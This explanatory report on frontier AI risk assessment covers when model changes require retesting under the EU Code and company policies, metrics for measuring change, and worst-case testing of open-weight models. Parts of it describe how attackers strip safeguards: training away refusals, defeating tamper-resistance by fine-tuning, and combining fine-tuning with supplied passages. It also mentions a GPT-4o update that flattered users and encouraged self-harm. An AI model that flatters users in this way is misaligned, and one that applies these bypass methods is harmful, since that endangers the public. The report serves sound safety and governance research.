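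OpenAI's o1 is an older case that shows the danger of relying on a weaker version. thezvi's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that the company ran its tests for severe risks on an earlier checkpoint, which followed instructions less well than the released model. Asked why OpenAI did not test the current version and revise the card, the employee answered that progress was so fast that the company had to write more of these cards. The employee added that the tests were meant more to certify that models were not dangerous than to show off their capabilities. That is a reason to test the stronger version, because a weaker version's low score does not show that the stronger one is safe.

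**Claude Sonnet 5.** Anthropic ran only automated tests of chemical and biological risk on Sonnet 5, as it later did on Opus 5, because Sonnet 5 "does not push the capability frontier". It judged Sonnet 5 broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and carried over its conclusion that Opus 4.8 gave limited help to people who could not otherwise develop novel weapons. It was less certain how much either model might speed up the work of people who already had the expertise.

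Anthropic had in turn compared Opus 4.8 with Claude Mythos Preview, so the comparisons form a short chain. Anthropic also ran new automated tests on Sonnet 5, including on a helpful-only version, so it did not rely only on the earlier conclusion.

Anthropic gave Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time, only to a small number of trusted partners, so being weaker than Mythos 5 does not make a model safe to release widely. Anthropic made a more useful comparison in cybersecurity. It gave Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both of which it considered more capable.

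Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 after finding that it did not differ substantially from Opus 4.6 on any of its key risks, according to thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. thezvi objected that the list of risks still left out cybersecurity, even after Mythos. The omission probably did not change the decision, because thezvi thought the two models had similar cyber abilities. But a finding of "no substantial difference" covers only the risks a company compares.

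Claude Opus 5 would have failed a literal version of the benchmark condition in biology, because it scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on some tests. Anthropic would have had to argue that those differences were negligible or immaterial.

Anthropic also drew on its rating of an earlier model, Fable 5, to judge Opus 5's alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. It had rated Fable 5's risk as very low, and it gave Opus 5 the same rating because the new model was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying traits. Some weeks later, in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations had increased its uncertainty. If that uncertainty extends to Fable 5, it also weakens the rating for Opus 5, although Anthropic had tested Opus 5's behaviour separately.

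## Deciding when a change calls for new tests

Larkmoor will keep changing Lark after testing and releasing it. Over the next year, Larkmoor might train the model further, connect it to new tools and let customers use more computation on each task. It can't repeat every test after each change, so it needs a rule for deciding which changes call for new tests.

A material change is one large enough to undermine the conclusion of an earlier risk assessment. Whether a change is material depends on why the developer accepted the risk. Suppose Larkmoor accepted Lark's biology risk because the model fell just short of being useful to a novice. A five-point rise on a biology test could then be material. If Larkmoor had instead assumed that Lark could help a novice and relied on filters to prevent it, the same rise might matter little, but a weaker filter would matter a great deal. Larkmoor should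 write down its reason for accepting each risk so that later staff can check changes against it.

### What triggers a new assessment under the EU Code

Measure 7.6 of the Code's safety chapter works in this way. A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risk. Samwald and colleagues give these examples:

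- A condition that the signatory had listed in the report as one that would defeat its justification has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or opportunities to act have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training, additional tools or more computation at the time of use.
- People use the model differently, or companies build it into different products.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
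- New evidence or better testing methods suggest that the old assessment was materially inaccurate.

Lark could need a new assessment even if Larkmoor never changed it. A serious attack using a competitor's similar model might justify one, as might a better way of testing. For example, AISI's time horizon estimate for cyber tasks rose sharply when AISI raised the token limit. A developer that had relied on the lower estimate would have had good reason to reassess its model.

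To update its report, the signatory has to go through the full risk assessment again, although it can reuse any parts that are still appropriate. For a deliberate change, it must finish both the assessment and the updated report before the changed model reaches the market. If Larkmoor wants to give Lark a code environment on 1 June and the change is material, it must do the testing before that date. For changes it discovers later, such as a new jailbreak, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish both.

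The AI Office must receive the updated report within five business days of the signatory's final approval. The Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the signatory is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report. This extension does not let the signatory postpone the tests.

Signatories must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with three exceptions. No update is due if:

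- the model's capabilities, tendencies and opportunities to act have not changed since the last report or update;
- the signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk the signatory has identified.

Read literally, the exception for unchanged models does not apply after even a small change. The exception for an upcoming release depends on a forecast of the launch date. The Code does not specify what happens if the launch slips, but the natural reading is that the update then falls due. None of these exceptions cancels the duty to respond to a material change, so a signatory that discovers a serious flaw in its tests cannot use a new model three weeks away as a reason to wait.

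### Lighter tests between full assessments

To catch material changes, Measure 1.2 requires signatories to run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose and justify in their safety frameworks. They can define these points by time, training computation, stage of development, who has access, computation at the time of use, or the tools available to the model. If the results are worrying, the signatory has to widen or deepen its assessment, and may have to repeat it in full.

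In METR's sample framework, a hypothetical developer runs lighter tests each time effective compute doubles. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method that get more out of the same hardware. The developer also tests after each stage of post-training, after a surprising benchmark result, and before it gives new teams access to the model, adds tools, or uses the model for significant internal operations.

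A variety of triggers is useful because each can miss changes that another would catch. A trigger based on doublings of effective compute would not prompt new tests when Larkmoor connects Lark to a code environment, as it plans to do. Scheduled tests would eventually cover the connection, but perhaps months after customers had started using it.

Test results can also change a company's view of a model quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that tests over "the past few days", along with expert assessments, had shown large advances in its forthcoming model Astra. The company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. If it had tested only every six months, it might have reached that conclusion much later.

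### When developers test again

Anthropic and OpenAI now rely on broad judgments about what counts as a significant change. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's undated *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the EU Code and California's SB 53.

| | EU Code | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
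| Event that prompts new analysis | Anything that materially undermines the reasons for accepting the risk | Public release of a model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed | Same test as the Code, with updates "as appropriate" |
| Regular interval | Six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering all public models | A decision every six months on whether to update |
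| Lighter tests | Required at trigger points the signatory has justified | No trigger points specified | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them |

Anthropic's Risk Reports describe the dangers of all its public models and some internal ones, and the measures it takes against those dangers. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release, but it must publish a separate analysis when a new model meets the condition in the table. The policy does not define "significantly more capable".

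This condition doesn't cover changes in access. If Anthropic released a model slightly weaker than Mythos 5 to the general public, and not just to trusted partners, the policy would not require a separate analysis, although far more people could misuse the model. The next Risk Report would cover it within six months, and Anthropic publishes a system card at release. The policy is also voluntary, and Anthropic addresses some legal duties in other documents, so it may run lighter tests that the policy doesn't mention.

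From October 2024 until it rewrote its policy in February 2026, Anthropic aimed to reassess a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. The interval had previously been three months, which Anthropic found pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. On the policy's update page, Anthropic (2026) also reports finishing one round of tests three days late and says the extra time improved their quality. Dropping the numerical triggers gave the company more flexibility but removed a rule that outsiders could check without knowing what Anthropic considers significant.

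OpenAI's framework follows Measure 7.6 closely, but its wording is looser in several places. The Code exempts a model from the six-monthly update only if its capabilities, tendencies and opportunities to act are unchanged. OpenAI requires only that the model's capabilities have not "materially changed". A model that had gained new tools but scored much the same on tests might therefore be exempt under OpenAI's wording but not under the Code's. OpenAI's examples of reasons for an update also omit additional tools and more computation at the time of use. OpenAI might still treat such changes as material, but the framework does not make this clear.

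OpenAI's Preparedness Framework combines "Scalable Evaluations", which take few resources, with less frequent and more rigorous "Deep Dives", according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. This resembles the Code's combination of light and full assessments. In its separate governance framework, OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may later be found able to do. That is a good reason to retest old models occasionally, even if nobody has changed them.

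For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, external duties are clearer than the companies' own rules. xAI has signed the safety chapter and Google probably has, so Measures 1.2 and 7.6 should apply to both regardless of their own policies. Meta has not signed, but it must publish its own criterion for a substantial modification if it trains a model large enough to fall under SB 53. A reviewer should take each company's retesting rule from the newest edition of its policy, because comparisons of these policies go out of date quickly. For example, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since rewritten.

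### Measuring how far a model has changed

Words such as "material" and "significant" would be easier to apply if developers could measure the difference between two versions. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) examined how to do this in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. They are outside experts, and their conclusions are not the Commission's position. They asked when a modified model should count as a new one under the AI Act, not when to repeat dangerous-capability tests, but their methods are relevant to both questions.

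To compare the capability profiles of two model versions, testers estimate each version's level in four broad cognitive domains from its results on tasks of known difficulty. They then add up the absolute differences between the two versions' levels in each domain, a measure known as the L1 distance. If Lark's levels are 4.0, 3.5, 4.2 and 3.0 before an update and 4.3, 3.5, 4.0 and 3.6 afterwards, the distance is 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.1.

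An alternative is to use only the largest single difference, here 0.6, which would show whether any one ability had changed sharply but would ignore smaller changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the L1 distance because it covers every domain and adds up over successive updates, as long as each ability keeps moving in the same direction. If one update raised an ability by 0.3 and the next reversed that change, the distances would total 0.6 even though the model was back where it started.

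The L1 distance counts a loss of ability the same as a gain, so Larkmoor, which is mainly worried about gains, should look at the individual differences as well as the total. Because the domains are broad, a profile would also miss improvement at only a few specific tasks. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and accept it because the law defines general-purpose models by their breadth. It is a serious weakness for dangerous capabilities, since an update that improved only Lark's ability to exploit software flaws might barely alter its profile.

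**Comparing answers item by item.** Testers can instead give both versions the same questions and check how often they choose the same answers. Two versions with equal scores may succeed on different questions, which a profile would miss. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a measure called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement, which Goel and colleagues introduced in 2025. It corrects for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

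CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Testers calculate the observed agreement on each question by multiplying the probabilities that the two models assign to each option and adding the products. They then average the results across all questions. The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies as these two would reach. It equals p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1), where k is the number of options per question and p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models assign to the correct option.

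Suppose two versions of Lark each give one definite answer to every question in a four-option test. Each answers 80% of the questions correctly, and they agree on 90%. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3, or about 0.653, so CAPA is (0.9 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. A score of 1 means the models always make the same choice with complete confidence, 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and −1 means complete disagreement.

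An unchanged model can score below 1 when compared with itself. If a model assigns 70% probability to the right answer and 10% to each of three wrong ones on every question, its observed agreement with itself is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. The expected agreement is also 0.52, so CAPA is 0. Larkmoor should therefore score the original version against itself first, then check whether later scores fall below that figure. A single fixed limit for all models could flag an unchanged model that spreads its probability across several answers.

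CAPA has other limits as a safety test. It shows that answers have changed, but not whether they improved. It can also stay high when a model's answers stay the same on all but the few hardest questions and improve greatly on those, which may be the most relevant to danger. CAPA was also designed for multiple-choice questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a version for other formats but note that its inventors had not tested it. Larkmoor could therefore use CAPA more easily on a set of virology questions than on a simulated network attack.

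Both kinds of comparison require extensive testing. Predicting the change in behaviour from the type and amount of modification would take fewer resources. For fine-tuning, possible predictors include cost, computation, the amount and variety of data, and the number of parameters changed. For distillation, they also include features of the teacher model. For quantisation, the main one is how far the developer reduces numerical precision.

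No prediction is needed for a new storage format, different chips or faster algorithms if the outputs stay identical, because such changes cannot alter behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues also set aside better prompts, tools and sampling methods, because these do not change the underlying model. Larkmoor cannot do the same when it decides what to retest, because Measure 7.6 expressly mentions tools and computation at the time of use, and both have produced large differences in test scores.

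Predicting the effects of the remaining changes would require experiments, which Pacchiardi and colleagues propose but did not run. Researchers would apply one method, such as quantisation, at several strengths to several models and measure how much each model's capability profile changed. If the strength reliably predicted the size of that change, a regulator could set a limit on strength instead of testing every modified model. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest starting with the few methods that probably account for most modified models.

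The fine-tuning results for Qwen3 show why a simple predictor may fail. The largest model needed nearly twenty times as many examples to reach a similar cyber score when it was trained on simulated runs instead of real ones, so a limit based on the number of examples would have treated these two modifications very differently. Whether a modification adds or removes a skill also matters, since Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that adding one is much harder.

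### Why there is no agreed threshold

Each of these methods produces a number, but someone still has to decide how large it must be for a modified model to count as new. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't set this threshold, because they regard it as a policy and legal choice and lacked data on how many modified models would exceed each possible threshold. The Commission's indicator for outside modifiers, a third of the original training computation, is meant only to determine who is responsible for a model. It would be a poor trigger for tests, because training on a few hundred well-chosen examples can raise cyber scores noticeably with a tiny fraction of that computation.

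Another solution is to approve a range of future changes in advance. The AI Act allows this for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. If the provider planned a change and covered it in the original assessment, the change does not count as a substantial modification. Larkmoor might want to promise that any fine-tune using fewer than a million examples will raise Lark's cyber score by at most four points, and then test only larger fine-tunes.

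Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that could support such a promise and are "sceptical" that one will appear soon. What a model learns depends on the data, and with current training methods it is generally impossible to guarantee the result before seeing that data. Training on a million customer emails might leave Lark's hacking ability unchanged, while training on five hundred examples of successful attacks could improve it considerably.

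That argument concerns changes to the weights. Larkmoor can test many other changes in advance, such as a new tool or token limit, because these already exist or are easy to imitate. If it gives Lark a code environment during the first full assessment, it can add one later without a new assessment, as long as the real environment gives Lark no more freedom than the test one did.

### How small updates add up

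Suppose Lark scores 50% on a cybersecurity benchmark at its last full assessment. Larkmoor decides that a rise of up to four points is too small to matter. It then makes five updates, and each adds three points. The numbers are invented:

| Update | Score | Rise since previous version | Rise since last fully tested version | Full tests under a fixed baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Further training | 53% | 3 | 3 | No |
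| 2. Web search | 56% | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| 3. Higher token limit | 59% | 3 | 3 | No |
| 4. Code environment | 62% | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| 5. Further training | 65% | 3 | 3 | No |

If Larkmoor compares each version only with the one before, every update passes and Larkmoor never repeats the full tests. The fifth version scores 15 points higher than the last fully tested one, nearly four times the rise Larkmoor had decided to tolerate. A reviewer who checked the updates one at a time would find nothing wrong.

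As with a chain of reference models, the remedy is a fixed baseline. Larkmoor compares every update with the last *fully tested* version, as the last two columns show. The second update is six points above that version, so Larkmoor has to run full tests before releasing it. If the risk is still acceptable, the second update becomes the new baseline. This is safe only because in a full assessment Larkmoor judges whether a score of 56% is acceptable in itself, not whether it is close to 50%. Over the five updates, Larkmoor would run two full assessments and never release a version more than three points above one it had fully tested.

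The baseline for comparison has to be an earlier version of the model, not that version's old score. If Larkmoor has improved its test software since the last assessment, it should rerun the earlier version with the new software. Otherwise it might mistake better testing for a more capable model. It should also keep a separate tally for each risk, because a fall in biology scores does not offset a rise in cybersecurity scores.

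Larkmoor must also count every kind of change. Three of the five updates did not change Lark's weights. If the rule covered only further training, the company would record a rise of six points instead of 15. Larkmoor could have saved work by including web search, the higher token limit and the code environment in its first full assessment. Only the two rounds of training would then have been new.

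Measure 7.6 is best read as requiring a fixed baseline, because the question is whether something has undermined the Model Report's justification, which rests on the last full assessment. The six-monthly update provides a second check, but only for a signatory's most capable models, so nobody would automatically catch the same gradual rise in Lark Mini.

Anthropic's condition for a separate analysis is more vulnerable to drift. Anthropic compares a new model with any model whose risks it has publicly analysed, even if only in a system card. A series of releases, each a little more capable than the last and each with its own card, might never meet the condition. The regular Risk Reports limit the problem because they must cover every public model at least twice a year.

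### Disputes over whether a release was new enough

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, and critics objected. The company answered that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so did not need its own card. In the same week, OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to keep publishing safety findings "with each frontier model release". It listed six earlier examples: GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5.

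That list makes OpenAI's answer harder to accept, because OpenAI had published findings for releases that were not its most capable general models. Operator and deep research were agents built for particular kinds of work, and o3-mini was a smaller model. OpenAI may have had a good reason to treat GPT-4.1 differently, such as having already tested a model that was stronger in every relevant risk area. But saying that GPT-4.1 was not a "frontier" model states only the conclusion of that argument. Outsiders could check the argument only if OpenAI named the stronger model and published a comparison for each risk.

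SB 53 has since attached legal penalties to a similar question, whether a model has been "substantially modified". Failing to publish the report the law requires for such a model can cost up to $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can take a violation to court, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). A non-exhaustive search found no public dispute in 2026 over the meaning of this phrase.

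The closest case is GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released without a separate system card. Critics of the release did not base their complaint on SB 53. If Pro differs from the ordinary model only in using more computation for each answer, OpenAI could argue that it did not modify the model.

That argument would not be enough under Measure 7.6, which gives more computation at the time of use as an example of a change that can be material. Under SB 53, the answer depends first on the developer's own published criterion. OpenAI presents its governance framework as the document that SB 53 requires, but the framework does not define "substantially modified". The closest passage, on updating reports after material changes, applies to models covered by the EU AI Act. Neither OpenAI nor its critics could use the framework to show whether SB 53 required a separate report for Pro.

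## Testing open-weight models for later modification

Larkmoor can test each change to Lark before customers receive it, but outsiders can change Wren without telling Larkmoor. Before publishing Wren, the company therefore has to estimate what a capable outsider could turn the model into.

### What changes when the weights are public

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users of an open-weight model can switch off any filters that come with it. Users can also train away the model's refusals, and even harmless fine-tuning sometimes weakens refusals by accident.

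The developer also cannot withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025, because it cannot delete the copies people have downloaded. Casper and colleagues report more than 3 million downloads of the model a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

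The people who download a model differ greatly in skill. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish ordinary users, who rely on published jailbreaks, from skilled developers, professional engineering teams, and organisations with resources like those of an AI company. (Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which develops the open-weight GLM models, wrote the framework together.) A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result for ordinary users to download. Larkmoor's scenario for Wren should therefore include an expert who modifies the model and a novice who uses the modified version, because a scenario in which one novice does both would underestimate the danger.

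### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills, a computing budget of at least a million dollars and the ability to collect specialist data, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They then trained the model as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's most effective training methods.

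The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They also trained it further in biology, with web search, and in cybersecurity, with a programming environment. They left out self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI's safety framework tracks, because the model was far from dangerous in that area and they doubted fine-tuning would change this.

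| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Closed comparison model | OpenAI's o3, in a helpful-only version | o3 as released, since it refused only 0.7% of the time |
| Open comparison models | DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking | None |
| Effect of the extra training | Large gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Slight gain on professional-level exercises, within the margin of error |
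| Result against o3 | One point better on one in-house test, worse on the others | No better on any test |

The modified gpt-oss model still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that ran four further biology tests, found it about as capable as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search. In simulated network attacks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints.

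OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model was also below High in both biology and cybersecurity.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might get stronger capabilities out of the model than they did. Their training data was fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. But few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. The result is good evidence of what most attackers could have done in 2025, but not a firm upper limit.

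The small gain in cybersecurity may not be typical of other models. gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to use tools, and most of its remaining failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. The Qwen3 model that gained almost ten points on cyber exercises from 486 examples probably had more left to learn. To find out which of the two models Wren resembles, Larkmoor has to run the experiment on Wren.

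A comparison like the one with o3 would also be less informative today. In 2025, a score below o3's implied a capability below "High". OpenAI has since treated several of its closed models as "High" or "Critical" in cybersecurity, so an open-weight model could now be well behind the best closed model and still be dangerous.

Besides fine-tuning a model, outsiders can merge it with another model, remove some of its parameters or edit its internal workings directly. Casper and colleagues report that no standard procedure covers all these methods, and that testing every combination would take too much computation. Wren could also respond to such changes differently from Finch, the older model that Larkmoor uses as its reference, so the two models' similar cybersecurity scores before modification do not show that they would be equally capable afterwards.

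### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Developers have tried to train models whose safeguards attackers cannot easily undo. Outside testers could usually defeat these methods with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. (Each step adjusts the model's weights using a small batch of examples.) A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the data before training, which leaves less for an attacker to recover.

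In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They searched the training documents for terms associated with biological threats. In the strictest version, they removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8–9% of the total. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the last part of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

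The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and performed about as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated ones. On questions about biological threats, they scored no better than chance when they had to evaluate each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about those threats for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning the material, and did so for more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid the other safeguards.

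The filtered models still answered well when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, prevented this. But an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages defeated every defence they tried.

Researchers disagree about how much this weakness matters. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model. But finding, connecting and applying the right passages is much of what makes an expert useful. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model without the background knowledge can do this as well as one with it.

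The computing for the 10,000 steps would cost about $200, according to *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. O'Brien and colleagues agree that a few thousand more steps would add little to the cost, and expect good data to be harder to obtain. The public dataset they used, along with related tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. That would deter an amateur, but not the attacker in OpenAI's scenario, who could spend at least a million dollars on computing alone.

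Filtering out only part of the relevant training data may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved several kinds of biology data in gpt-oss's training, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without that reduction. The *Deep Ignorance* models are small, process only text, and were tested only on multiple-choice questions, so the benefit of filtering for a model of Wren's size is uncertain. Filtering may suit cybersecurity less well because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

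Larkmoor has already trained Wren, so it could apply this method only to a later model. It would still have to run worst-case tests on that model, including tests in which the modified model can search the web and read scientific papers.

### Absolute danger and added risk

Worst-case scores do not settle whether Larkmoor should publish Wren. OpenAI asked whether attackers could bring gpt-oss up to "High", an absolute threshold, and whether its release would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology. The second question concerns marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is already possible with existing models and other means.

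**Absolute thresholds.** *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises leaving a margin of safety below the dangerous level, especially for models whose developers plan to publish the weights. Tse and colleagues likewise argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower capability level than a closed one. They leave the size of the difference to judgment and apply the lower threshold to the model *as released*, so a developer that has measured the modified version's capability has already accounted for part of the difference. The developer still needs some margin, because attackers' methods will improve and it cannot recall the model.

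**Marginal risk.** The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says there was broad agreement by January 2025 that decisions about openness should depend on marginal risk. A position paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and others strongly influenced this approach. One co-author explains in the Open Source Initiative's *New risk assessment framework offers clarity for open AI models* that the group found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added beyond that of other technologies.

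The result depends on which model the developer uses for comparison. Suppose Larkmoor compared Wren with a closed model whose filters work well. Attackers could not use all of that model's abilities, so counting them all as "already available" would make Wren's added risk look too small. Wallace and colleagues used o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker could get from it through jailbreaks. That choice was reasonable for o3, but it would be hard to defend for a model that only a few trusted partners can use.

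Wallace and colleagues compared their modified gpt-oss with other open-weight models that they had not modified. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others than it really was. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, overstating its danger is a safer error than understating it.

Tse and colleagues also use the comparison to decide how much testing a model needs. They recommend the most intensive tests and an outside audit for an open-weight release that surpasses the best closed models, and simplified tests for one well below them. This saves effort, but as closed models become more dangerous, the open-weight models that qualify for simplified tests can become more dangerous too. Larkmoor should exempt Wren from the full worst-case tests only if simpler tests place it far below the absolute threshold.

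### Whether small steps add up

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that total risk can keep rising while each release looks acceptable. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a demanding laboratory exercise with only a search engine. Four other companies then publish open-weight models that, once modified, raise this figure to 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. Modified Wren raises it to 33%, which is three percentage points above the best model already available but 23 points above the search engine alone.

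Larkmoor solved a similar problem by comparing each update to Lark with the last fully tested version. With open-weight models, other companies keep changing the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that developers have no common baseline and that risk could rise across the industry without anyone noticing. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* says that companies' safety policies are inconsistent about whether to compare a new model with today's models or with the technology people had before modern AI.

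Defenders of the marginal-risk approach can reply that withholding Wren would not bring the figure back down from 30% to 10%, because attackers already have the other four models. If Larkmoor used only the older baseline, it might give up a useful release because of risks that other companies had created. A hospital or a bank, for example, could protect itself by running Wren on its own computers to look for security flaws.

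This reply depends on the models being interchangeable, which equal scores do not guarantee. A new model may be easier to fine-tune or cheaper to run. AISI found DeepSeek V4-Pro comparable to the closed Claude Opus 4.5 on short cyber tasks. On tasks that both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus $12.50. An attacker could make more than 40 times as many attempts with V4-Pro for the same money.

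*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, adds that some harms grow with the number of users. If Wren gives bad medical advice, more people will get that advice as its user base grows, whatever rival models do.

Another reply is to keep the marginal comparison but add a fixed ceiling. Wallace and colleagues also recommend considering absolute risk, because a series of small advances could eventually reach a dangerous level. If Larkmoor sets its ceiling at 35%, it can publish Wren at 33%, but not a later model that adds another three points. The ceiling should take priority even when the marginal risk is small.

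A ceiling limits only the companies that adopt it. Soon after OpenAI's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar capability without comparable evaluations, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. GovAI warns that one company's lower standards could lead many others to relax theirs at the same time. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of practice in several countries, found no widely adopted standard for deciding when to publish the weights of an advanced model.

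Tse and colleagues would let the acceptable level of capability rise as society gets better at resisting attacks, for example through wider screening of DNA orders. This is sensible in principle, since the same model does less harm where defences are better. But a developer should raise the limit only after those defences are working, because it cannot recall a released model if they are never put in place.

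### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for models from January to September 2025.

| Open-weight model | 70 short cyber tasks | The Last Ones, a simulated network attack |
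|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, about 4 months behind | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months behind |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, about 5 months behind | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out 7 months earlier |

The closest matches on the short tasks stayed the same when AISI used a larger set of tasks and raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million. AISI considers the network attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and a model may get stuck for reasons unrelated to cybersecurity. AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to bring out their best performance.

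UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results, so Larkmoor could not use them to estimate how far open-weight models trail in biology. Even in cybersecurity, the gap may change. AISI saw some of the largest jumps in capability with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, and does not claim that open-weight models will match them within seven months.

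The measured gap can also vary with the tests used. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a wider range of abilities and found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

A closed developer can use the estimate to judge roughly how long its access restrictions can delay attackers. If an open-weight model with similar cyber abilities appears six months later, defenders have about six months to fix the flaws that the closed model can find.

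### What developers and governments tested in 2026

Few developers have published worst-case tests. Casper and colleagues considered leading open-weight models, many of them from 2025, and knew of only one, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. It reported no results of its own for cybersecurity, the model's security as an agent, or safeguards, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai was more cautious with the next version, GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, say that selected security partners tested it first, wider access followed, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. They do not say whether those evaluations included adversarial fine-tuning.

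Staged release gives a developer time to change its mind before releasing a model's weights. Results from the earlier stages are still not sufficient, because safeguards that worked while the company hosted the model may fail once outsiders have the weights. Tse and colleagues therefore count a change in how a company releases a model as a reason to test it again.

When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 after its release, the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench. Removing its refusals would therefore probably have barely changed its scores on such tasks, though specialist training might have raised them.

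The biology results leave a larger gap. CAISI measured how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, and it did not test a version with the refusal training removed. The results show that GLM-5.2 answered more often than the US models CAISI tested, but not how much a modified version could help someone make a biological weapon.

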